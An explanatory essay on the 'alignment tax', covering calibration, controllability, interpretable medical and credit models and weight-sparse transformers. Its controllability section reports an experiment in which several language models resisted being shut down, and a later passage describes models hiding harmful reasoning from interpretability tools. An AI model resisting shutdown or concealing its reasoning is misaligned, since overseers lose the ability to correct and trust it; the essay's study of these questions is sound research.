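# Whether interpretability, controllability and calibration make AI systems more useful or less

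## What it means for a safety property to cost usefulness

Interpretability, controllability and calibration affect whether people can rely on an AI system, and researchers usually class all three as safety properties. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out why the system produced an output. Controllability is the degree to which a chosen party can direct, correct or stop it. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, so that 70% of the answers a calibrated system gives at 70% confidence are right. Some researchers hold that each property reduces what a system can do, while others hold that the three are a large part of what makes a system worth using. A company that expects to lose customers by adding one of these properties has a reason to leave it out.

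### The three properties

A simple spam filter might give an email two points for the word "prize" and three for an unknown sender, then send any email that reaches five points to the spam folder. This filter is highly interpretable because people can see within seconds why it filtered a message. A large neural network might sort the same mail more accurately, but it is less interpretable. An engineer can print all its weights, but people can't tell from them why it filtered a message.

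If a program is clearing old files from a computer and its owner notices that it has started on the wrong folder and types "stop", the program is controllable by the owner to the extent that it stops. Theorists study a harder version called the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes the problem difficult, because a machine that never did anything would meet the other requirements.

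Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched them off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply reduced that to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the prompt explained how to comply. Few safety measures are less burdensome than a sentence or two of instruction. Thorstad argues that the technical schemes theorists have proposed for the general problem are much more burdensome and greatly reduce performance. How much usefulness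 is lost to controllability evidently depends on the method and on how much assurance it is supposed to give.

Calibration is the easiest of the three to put a number on. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

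ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10 points | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 50 points | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |

The expected calibration error is 4 + 8 + 10 = 22 percentage points, or 0.22. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get both of its 50% answers wrong a quarter of the time by chance.

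### Capability and usefulness

Now suppose that a second model also gets six of the ten questions right, but states 60% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error is zero. The two models have the same capability, meaning how well a system can perform tasks. Researchers measure capability by benchmarks or by training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. But the models differ in usefulness, meaning the value a system delivers to a particular party. A user of the first model who rechecks every answer given at less than 90% confidence will recheck six answers and catch all four mistakes. A user of the second can't tell from the stated confidence which answers to recheck, and six chosen at random will include 2.4 mistakes on average.

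So the model with the worse calibration score is more useful here, because its confidence separates good answers from bad ones. Calibration makes a model more useful only if its stated confidence also varies with the quality of its answers. A benchmark that counts right answers would show no difference between the two models.

A safety property can also make a system less useful to some people while benefiting others. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, recounts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the company launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder. The safeguards made the product worse for some customers without making the underlying model worse at drawing, and they presumably gave OpenAI some protection from scandal. The rival generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and were more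 widely adopted, though Leike points out that the products differed in other ways too.

### The alignment tax

What a developer loses by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one is commonly called the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, the developer loses nothing by aligning the system and might as well do it. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

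Leike distinguishes three kinds of tax. A performance tax is performance lost relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who supply feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is delay. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, had a development tax of 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The delay for such training had by then shrunk from about nine months to three. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had made nearly the same distinctions from the buyer's side, asking whether a safe system can match its rivals on performance, cost and date. A system may match them on one measure but not another. For example, a safe system that works just as well but arrives 100 days late loses if the race is to build the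 first system, but hardly suffers if the economy changes over decades.

Most technical papers measure only the performance tax, and they do so with benchmarks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on a general set of tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A fall from 70 to 67 is therefore a tax of three points, and a rise is a negative tax. The definition is clear, but nobody can tell from it how much a three-point fall matters.

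Leike prefers to measure the loss in computing power. Suppose an aligned model does worse than its unaligned counterpart at some task, but can match it by making several attempts and keeping the best. If this takes T% more compute at inference (the stage at which a trained model answers requests), the tax is T%. For example, if the aligned model has to attempt every task twice to match its counterpart, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

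Now suppose the aligned model needs four runs, but only on one task in ten. Leike's post gives 4 × 10% = 40%. That figure counts all four runs, including the one that the unaligned model would have needed anyway. Counted the same way, two runs on every task would come to 200%, not 100%. The extra is three runs on a tenth of the tasks, which is 30%. Over a hundred tasks, ninety single runs and ten sets of four make 130 runs, against 100 for the unaligned model. (A tax of 40% would be right if the system tried every task once, threw away the failures and then started four fresh runs.)

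The measure works only when there is a way to tell which answer is better, which is easy for code that can be tested but hard for legal advice. It also fails when the model refuses to answer, because no amount of extra compute will recover that answer.

The tax that developers can accept depends on how the AI system is used. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can easily switch. AI systems that do alignment research don't have to compete for customers in this way. If their work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. Leike could imagine accepting a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times in such a case.

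The safety tax need not be the same for every task. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) proposes using very expensive, very safe agents only for the few tasks that could end in catastrophe. If those tasks make up 0.1% of all actions and each costs 100 times as much, total costs rise by about 10%. Gooen considers this small, but it is the same figure that worried Leike. The plan requires identifying dangerous tasks in advance. Gooen suggests designing the work so that only a few agents handle them, just as firms limit who can access their bank accounts.

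Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax, according to LessWrong: developers and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. The two are connected because, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes, developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to general capabilities. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, has described, from the developers' side, how much of the tax they will actually accept.

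### The trade-off frontier

Every system that developers know how to build can be plotted as a point on a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Many of these systems are worse than another known system on both counts. Once those are removed, the remaining points form a line that slopes down from left to right, called the trade-off frontier. A developer whose system is on the frontier can make it safer only by giving up capability. This is true by definition, because a system that could be made safer without losing capability would not be on the frontier.

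A new technique makes new combinations of safety and usefulness possible, and it can move the whole frontier outward. A developer can then have more of both than before. But the new frontier also slopes down, so moving along it still means giving up some of one to get more of the other.

Many disputes about the alignment tax confuse a move along the frontier with a shift of the frontier itself. For example, Cameron Berg and colleagues at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, discuss RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer) in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). They point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 is both far more useful and far better aligned than the raw model it came from. A commenter under the essay objected that RLHF still carries a tax, because the model would probably be more capable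 still if the people rating its outputs rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. Both can be right, since Berg and colleagues compare a model that had RLHF with one that did not, while the commenter compares two ways of doing RLHF. The tax can be negative on the first comparison and positive on the second, so no experiment will settle the argument until the two sides agree on a baseline.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how training can improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness without eliminating it. It starts from the idea that only a few of the tokens (words or word fragments) in a model's output matter for safety. The method builds a safe "teacher" by adjusting the model's internal activity, picks out the tokens that matter for safety, and trains the model to imitate the teacher on those tokens alone. It needed 100 harmful examples and no general-purpose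 data, less than 1% of the data earlier methods used. The resulting models did well on seven safety benchmarks and lost only a little on five benchmarks of general capability.

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of how far such progress can go. It treats safety as a direction in the space of a model's internal representations, and capability as a set of directions in the same space. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability directions, which for a direction of length one is the squared cosine of the angle between them. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, so a developer can change safety without affecting capability. At 60 degrees it is a quarter, and at zero degrees any change to safety is entirely a change to capability. Part of the tax arises because a model has to fit many features into limited space, and this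 part shrinks towards zero as the model's dimension grows. The rest comes from the structure of the data and remains however large the model is. The result assumes that models represent such features linearly, which is a real restriction. If they do, larger models will lose less capability when they are aligned, but the loss will not fall below the part that comes from the data.

### Why some costs may be unavoidable

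Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that any powerful AI will come with dials that have "safer but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. One dial is the amount of testing before release. A developer who cared only about capability would still do some testing because it improves the product, but past a certain point, each further week of tests takes staff, money and computers away from the next model. Another dial is human approval, since an AI that waits for people to understand its plans will act more slowly. Withholding internet access, money or spare computers also makes a system safer but less capable. Holding it to a cautious reading of laws and social customs has the same effect, because it rules out some actions that would have worked very well.

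Hardly anyone would dispute these examples, which concern time, permission and resources. No training method removes the need for these. Formal models of competition between developers often assume a similar trade-off. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes a model, built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, which assumes that each developer divides its spending between safety and performance, so money spent on one is unavailable for the other.

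Byrnes thinks every proposal has a dial, so having one does not doom a proposal. For him, the useful question is how steep the trade-off is. The tax is infinite if a safe AI cannot do what an unsafe one can, however much time, money or compute it gets. He would reject a proposal with an infinite tax if the safe AI were also too weak to help with safety research. Otherwise, he prefers a lower tax because, as with ordinary taxes, more people will pay 0.1% than 80%, whatever the enforcement. Koen Holtman replied that the size of the tax is not the only consideration. If outsiders can check where a dial is set, a law can require a particular setting, and the owner's willingness to accept the tax matters less. Byrnes agreed about checking but still thought a low tax would help.

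*Safe but useless*, a page on the mathematics and AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the extreme case, in which making something safe leaves it useless. Its ideal example is a rock, which is perfectly safe and perfectly useless. Safety scissors are less extreme, since they are just sharp enough to cut paper and someone who tried could still cause injury with them. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safe, but then they no longer cut paper. The page's AI example is a superintelligent system that may output only one bit, confirming that a given theorem is provable from the standard axioms of set theory. People could probably trust that bit, because a separate program checks the proof, but nobody knows how to do enough good with it.

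The edge of a pair of scissors cuts both paper and fingers, so blunting it makes the scissors less useful. The sharp point is also dangerous, but it isn't needed for cutting paper, so rounding it off barely reduces their usefulness. In Young's terms, the edge lies at a narrow angle to the tool's purpose and the point at nearly a right angle. To claim that safety always or never reduces capability is to generalise from only one of these cases. We have to examine each safety property to find out which case it resembles.

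### The case for a negative tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Berg and colleagues argue that some techniques make a system more capable by aligning it, which is a stronger claim than that alignment reduces capability only slightly. Their main example is RLHF. Researchers developed it to make models behave better, and the leading laboratories all adopted it, including some that seem to care little about catastrophic risk, because a model without it could not compete. They also quote a 2022 finding by Anthropic that such training improved large models but made models with fewer than about ten billion parameters less capable. Berg and colleagues do not deny that trade-offs remain, but they argue that the right techniques can "shift the entire tradeoff curve". They recommend looking for these techniques because commercial pressure will then lead companies to adopt them rather than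 remove them.

RLHF is good evidence that this can happen, but the rest of the evidence is more mixed. The essay cites OpenAI's o1 as proof that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability, but OpenAI's public documents neither confirmed nor denied that o1 was trained that way. A follow-up, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025), lists ten further examples and concedes that not every technique will have a negative tax. Several of the ten, such as a method for refining plans over many rounds, look like ordinary capability research that happens to involve checking or feedback. Another averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF to keep most of its original abilities, which reduces a positive tax.

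By contrast, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work by Huang and colleagues in which safety training disturbed the reasoning of models built to reason at length. Researchers are now trying to repair this, for instance by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, concludes that the evidence justifies measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that safety must reduce usefulness.

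Berg and colleagues also appeal to opinion among researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents had expected their colleagues to lean towards agreeing with these statements.

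The survey supports less than it seems to. Nearly all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, so the sample was self-selected. Both statements are also extreme. As one reader complained, "some probability" could mean one in a million, and "mutually exclusive" allows no overlap. A researcher who thinks alignment reduces performance by 20% would readily reject the second statement. The survey report interprets the result as a sign that researchers think capabilities are advancing too fast for alignment work to add much, which has little to do with how much alignment reduces performance.

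### Replies to the negative tax

One reply under the essay distinguishes two of the quantities that the phrase "alignment tax" can refer to: the average amount by which alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI, and how much harder it is to build the nearest safe version of a transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work can make AI more useful on average while the safe version remains harder to build. Suppose the dangerous system would take 100 researcher-years and the safe one 150, and then an alignment technique makes all models easier to train, reducing the figures to 70 and 120. Users get better products that are worth the research effort. But the safe system still takes 50 researcher-years more than the dangerous one, which now takes 30 fewer than before.

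Berg and colleagues accepted the distinction. They answered that they were celebrating only techniques that would draw developers away from the dangerous system and towards the safe one, not every capability gain from alignment research. It is doubtful that RLHF belongs to this much narrower class, since it can teach one model to spot spam accounts and another to write convincing spam.

Another objection is that a property can help in ordinary use and fail against an adversary. Partial interpretability, for example, could make a model more useful without making it any safer. Tools that reveal some of a model's reasoning immediately help engineers fix its mistakes. But if the model were pursuing aims of its own, its harmful reasoning could occur where the tools do not reach, and training against what the tools detect would favour models whose harmful reasoning they miss.

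Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepts that security matters once a powerful adversary exists, but he thinks developers should first try to build systems that never become adversaries. In his view, even a partial improvement in understanding helps with that. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what future systems will be like, and an ordinary chatbot's benchmark score is weak evidence about that.

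The tax may also change as systems improve. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety spending a technology needs as a function of its capability. Some problems can be nearly solved for good, as error-correcting codes did for noisy signals with a small permanent overhead. Others, like computer security, grow with the technology because each advance opens new ways to attack. A negative tax measured on today's models would carry over to stronger ones if alignment is like error correction, but might not if it is like computer security. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety spending AI needs to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

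## Interpretable prediction models in medicine and lending

How much interpretability reduces accuracy is easiest to measure in models much simpler than a chatbot. These models predict one outcome from one row of a table, such as a patient's test results or a borrower's finances. Researchers can train an interpretable model and a black box (a model whose workings people can't follow) on the same table and compare their errors. Hospitals and lenders also have long experience choosing between the two types.

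### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Each model estimated a patient's risk of death. Doctors would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for them because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

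The project used logistic regression, an interpretable method that adds up weighted risk factors, although neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, the networks reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

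It did so because another interpretable model, trained on the project's data, had learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But the project was meant to predict risk before anyone had decided on treatment. A model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have recommended sending them home without the care that had kept them alive.

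Testing the models on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk was usually right. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that models score better on such a test when they learn these patterns. A black box with equal or better test accuracy would therefore have been less useful in the hospital, because it would probably have learned the same dangerous pattern and nobody could have seen it.

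The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they had not found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home too. With logistic regression, the researchers could inspect the weights and change the one for asthma from negative to positive. But logistic regression ranked the other patients less accurately, which would have led to worse care for some of them.

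By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had largely removed that price. They used a generalized additive model (GAM), which learns a separate curve for each feature of the patient and adds up the results. They also let it include some pairs of features:

score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is a feature such as age, fⱼ is its curve, and fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, and a doctor can check every step of its calculation. An average patient scores about −2.2, or a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises an otherwise average patient to at least −1.2, or a 23% risk.

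The team trained the model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUC scores were:

| Model | Interpretable | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
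| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, so the new model roughly matched them as well.

The model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a doctor could now set the asthma graph to zero or redraw it. In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. In a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based model had no rule for it.

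Correcting the asthma graph makes the model more useful to a doctor, though the model's score on the old test set should drop slightly because the pattern is true of those patients. Caruana notes, however, that the uncorrected model is a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually get.

Fixing the pneumonia model required medical knowledge as well as interpretability. The graph shows that asthma is associated with survival, but a reader has to know about intensive care to see why that is misleading. Larger models are also harder to check. A doctor can read all 56 graphs and curves in the pneumonia model, but the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing only the terms that contribute most to a particular patient's risk. This helps to explain one prediction, but a dangerous pattern could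 go unnoticed among the other terms.

### Why a simple model is often good enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well.

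Rudin's explanation is that a limited set of data rarely singles out one best model. Many different models fit it almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model available, the set contains every model for which

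L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. The pneumonia results fit this picture. With about 470 deaths among the test patients, chance alone can easily move an AUC by 0.01, and the five models in the table differ by less than 0.015. (Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all five faced the same patients.)

The argument implies that a simple, accurate model is likely, though not guaranteed, to exist under certain conditions. It is strongest when the data are noisy, because a complex model then has little fine detail to exploit. It also requires columns that are meaningful by themselves, such as age or blood pressure, unlike single pixels in a photograph.

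*Interpretable by Design* (2022) presents a model that classifies images and texts by asking a series of questions people can understand. The model did about as well as a black box that received answers to the same questions. But on five datasets, the best unrestricted black boxes beat the one limited to those answers by 0.7 to 15 percentage points. Most of the loss therefore came from limiting the inputs to things people can understand, and little came from combining them in an interpretable way. Language models built to be interpretable face the same difficulty because their input is raw text.

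Even where a good simple model exists, finding it can be hard. Rudin's approach is to search for the model that minimises

share of wrong answers + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, the search adds another rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible model could take longer than the age of the universe, but an algorithm called CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list of rules in under a minute. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product used in courts that is based on more than 130 factors.

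Using so many factors makes data-entry errors more likely, a problem that a benchmark would not reveal. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, most COMPAS forms will contain an error. With 130 entries and independent errors, 73% of forms would contain at least one.

Rudin also describes a case where interpretability improved accuracy. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. Comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out this benefit.

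However, Rudin's claim concerns data that analysts have already cleaned and organised into meaningful columns, and she accepts that interpretable models can take considerable expertise and computing power to build. In Leike's terms, a low performance tax may come with a high development tax. In the pneumonia study, too, medical experts had carefully divided continuous measurements into ranges for logistic regression, including ten ranges for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave their new model these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead over logistic regression.

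### How large the accuracy gap is

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes an early comparison by Johansson and colleagues (2011) of interpretable and black-box models on 16 classification tasks from biopharmaceutical research. The best black boxes, random forests, beat the best interpretable method by an average of less than 5 percentage points of accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The paper calls this a limited penalty. But the drawback of the 1990s pneumonia decision was a gap of 0.09 in AUC, so a penalty near the top of that range could matter a great deal to patients.

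Interpretable methods have improved since then. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 real-world datasets. Nine methods predicted a number on 137 of the datasets, and seven chose between two classes on the other 79. The best results in predicting numbers came from explainable boosting machines, which belong to the same family as Caruana's GAMs, and from symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. In choosing between classes, explainable boosting machines led slightly and one old method did badly, but the other methods' scores overlapped too much for the researchers to rank them.

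Computing time varied far more. One method, which searches for the smallest accurate decision tree much as CORELS searches for the shortest list of rules, produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method with very slightly worse predictions, but took about 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax". They capped the final training of each model at 300 seconds on a single processor core, so the extra time would usually be trivial for a hospital or bank. A hospital could use the benchmark to decide which interpretable method to try first, but not to estimate how much accuracy it would give up by choosing one, because the benchmark contains no black-box models.

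Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did include that comparison. A tabular foundation model trains in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Such models are among the most accurate available for tables, and they are black boxes. The researchers replaced the last stage of one with a weighted average of known cases:

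prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is the outcome of past case i (0 or 1) and wᵢ is its weight. If a patient's predicted risk is 0.8, the doctor can see which earlier patients produced that figure. The user can also choose how many cases the model should rely on. Average accuracy on 55 datasets was as follows:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of 32 runs | 83.33% |
| Black box, single run | 83.05% |
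| Nearest cases, number tuned for accuracy | 82.79% |
| Five nearest cases | 81.28% |

Miftachov and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy is negligible, which is true of the tuned version. But that version relied on about 12% of the past cases on average, or 120 in a table of 1,000, and few doctors would look through 120 records to check one prediction. Five records are manageable, but using only five lowers accuracy by about 1.8 points compared with a single run of the black box. This is the kind of trade-off frontier described earlier, and users can choose their point on it with a setting.

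However, only the last stage is interpretable. The user sees which cases the model treated as similar but not why, because the network computes the similarity internally. A doctor might notice that a pneumonia patient's five nearest cases all had asthma and all survived, but would have no asthma graph to correct.

Black-box models are still more accurate for some medical tasks. *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation* compared two models for predicting a dangerous change in heart rhythm that some drugs cause. A deep learning model was significantly more accurate than one that sorted patients into recognisable groups. The researchers thought the groups might still be more useful in a clinic, because a doctor could tell when a prediction didn't suit a particular patient. They did not test this with doctors, and the benefit would have to be large enough to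 make up for the extra cases the less accurate model missed.

### Whether people understand interpretable models

All these comparisons assume that a model with a simple form is easier for people to understand. Bell and colleagues (2022, also summarized by Garouani and colleagues) tested this assumption on models for public policy. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important features, and say how well they felt they understood it. The interpretable models were not inherently easier to understand than the black boxes, and more information about a model did not always help.

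The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which seems to support Rudin, but it also found that people did not understand simple models better, which weakens part of the case for them. The pneumonia study suggests a partial answer to this objection. The readers who mattered there were experts who had time to look for mistakes and could correct them, which is a different task from guessing a model's next output.

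Understanding a model's prediction also depends on knowing what its input features mean. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below 40,000 and their "character" is too low. The first reason is clear, but the second is useless to anyone who doesn't know how the bank measures character. The researchers asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. From the ten features that best predicted the outcome, they kept the five that people understood best. Accuracy remained high, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help anyone.

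### Why lenders pay for interpretability

Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to use interpretable models, whereas a hospital may choose one out of caution. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are turned down to a statement of the specific reasons. This duty is in the statute itself, so it does not depend on regulators' guidance about algorithms. Interpretability therefore helps a company sell a credit model, because lenders need some way of producing these reasons however accurate the model's predictions are.

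Regulation has long affected which models lenders use. Hall (2016), in *Predictive modeling*, wrote that analysts in banking and insurance often felt that regulation and paperwork restricted them to traditional linear models, while competition pushed them to try newer methods. How much accuracy they gave up is uncertain. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) tested a rule-based model on loan data and found that it performed almost as well as several black-box models and clearly better than a single decision tree. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, and the researchers ran the decision tree on default settings.

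The law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't require an interpretable model. A lender can use a black box and add a second program that explains its decisions. Rudin objects that such explanations can't be fully faithful, because a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. If the second program agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten. Even if it agrees every time, it may rely on different features and give the applicant a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. With an interpretable model, the lender can take the reasons directly from the calculation.

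Commercial incentives also work against interpretability. A company that charges for each prediction could lose income if customers learned that three rules predicted equally well. Rudin cites this as one reason courts still pay for COMPAS, and adds that bad predictions harm people other than those who profit from the model. Sellers also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that people should find it hard to raise a well-designed credit score without becoming more creditworthy. That is a good standard, but a score based on indirect signs of reliability may not meet it.

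Rudin has proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a ban might cover credit scoring. A weaker proposal would let organisations use a black box but make them report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. They would then have to try building one, and their customers could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth having.

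## Language models built to be interpretable

Rudin's argument for simple models depends on data columns that are meaningful on their own, which raw text lacks. Two organisations have tried to build interpretable language models anyway, and they disagree sharply about how large the penalty is. In November 2025, OpenAI released small models whose workings people can partly read, and estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. In June 2026, Guide Labs reported that interpretability carried only a small penalty for its model, Steerling-8B, and that this penalty does not grow with scale.

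### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token of text through a stack of layers. A network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units, called neurons. In an ordinary "dense" model, each neuron has thousands of connections and often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by giving the model few connections, so that spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections needed elsewhere.

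The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix (a table of weights) and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then a shrinking share of them over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

Even a sparse model has too many connections to examine at once, so the researchers studied 20 simple tasks separately. In each task the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A second algorithm then pruned the model to find the smallest set of parts, or nodes, that could still do the task. Like Rudin's search for short lists of rules, it minimised error plus a penalty for size, here the number of nodes kept. To remove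 a node, the algorithm froze it at its average value, so that it carried no information about the particular text. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which a model would get by giving the right answer a probability of 86% every time. The remaining nodes and the connections between them make up the circuit for that task.

The circuit for closing a quotation works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening quotation mark. One is active for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
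2. At the end of the string, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position.
4. A positive signal leads the model to write a double mark, and a negative signal a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model frozen. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, reports that deleting these connections makes the full model fail.

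Another circuit helped Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would write one bracket where it needed two. It did, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. They had found a flaw in ordinary models by studying an interpretable one, which is useful to researchers, though not to customers.

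These examples are favourable because the team chose circuits that looked simple. It fully worked through only three, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could have traced the circuit without already knowing which task to look at.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit can be small and easy to read without being what the full model uses. Gao and colleagues checked for this by freezing nodes at their average values, but they acknowledge a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which the circuits do not fully pass. Causal scrubbing replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with one from another text, and requires that nodes the explanation treats as equivalent be interchangeable. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a report from Anthropic's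 fellowship programme, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations".

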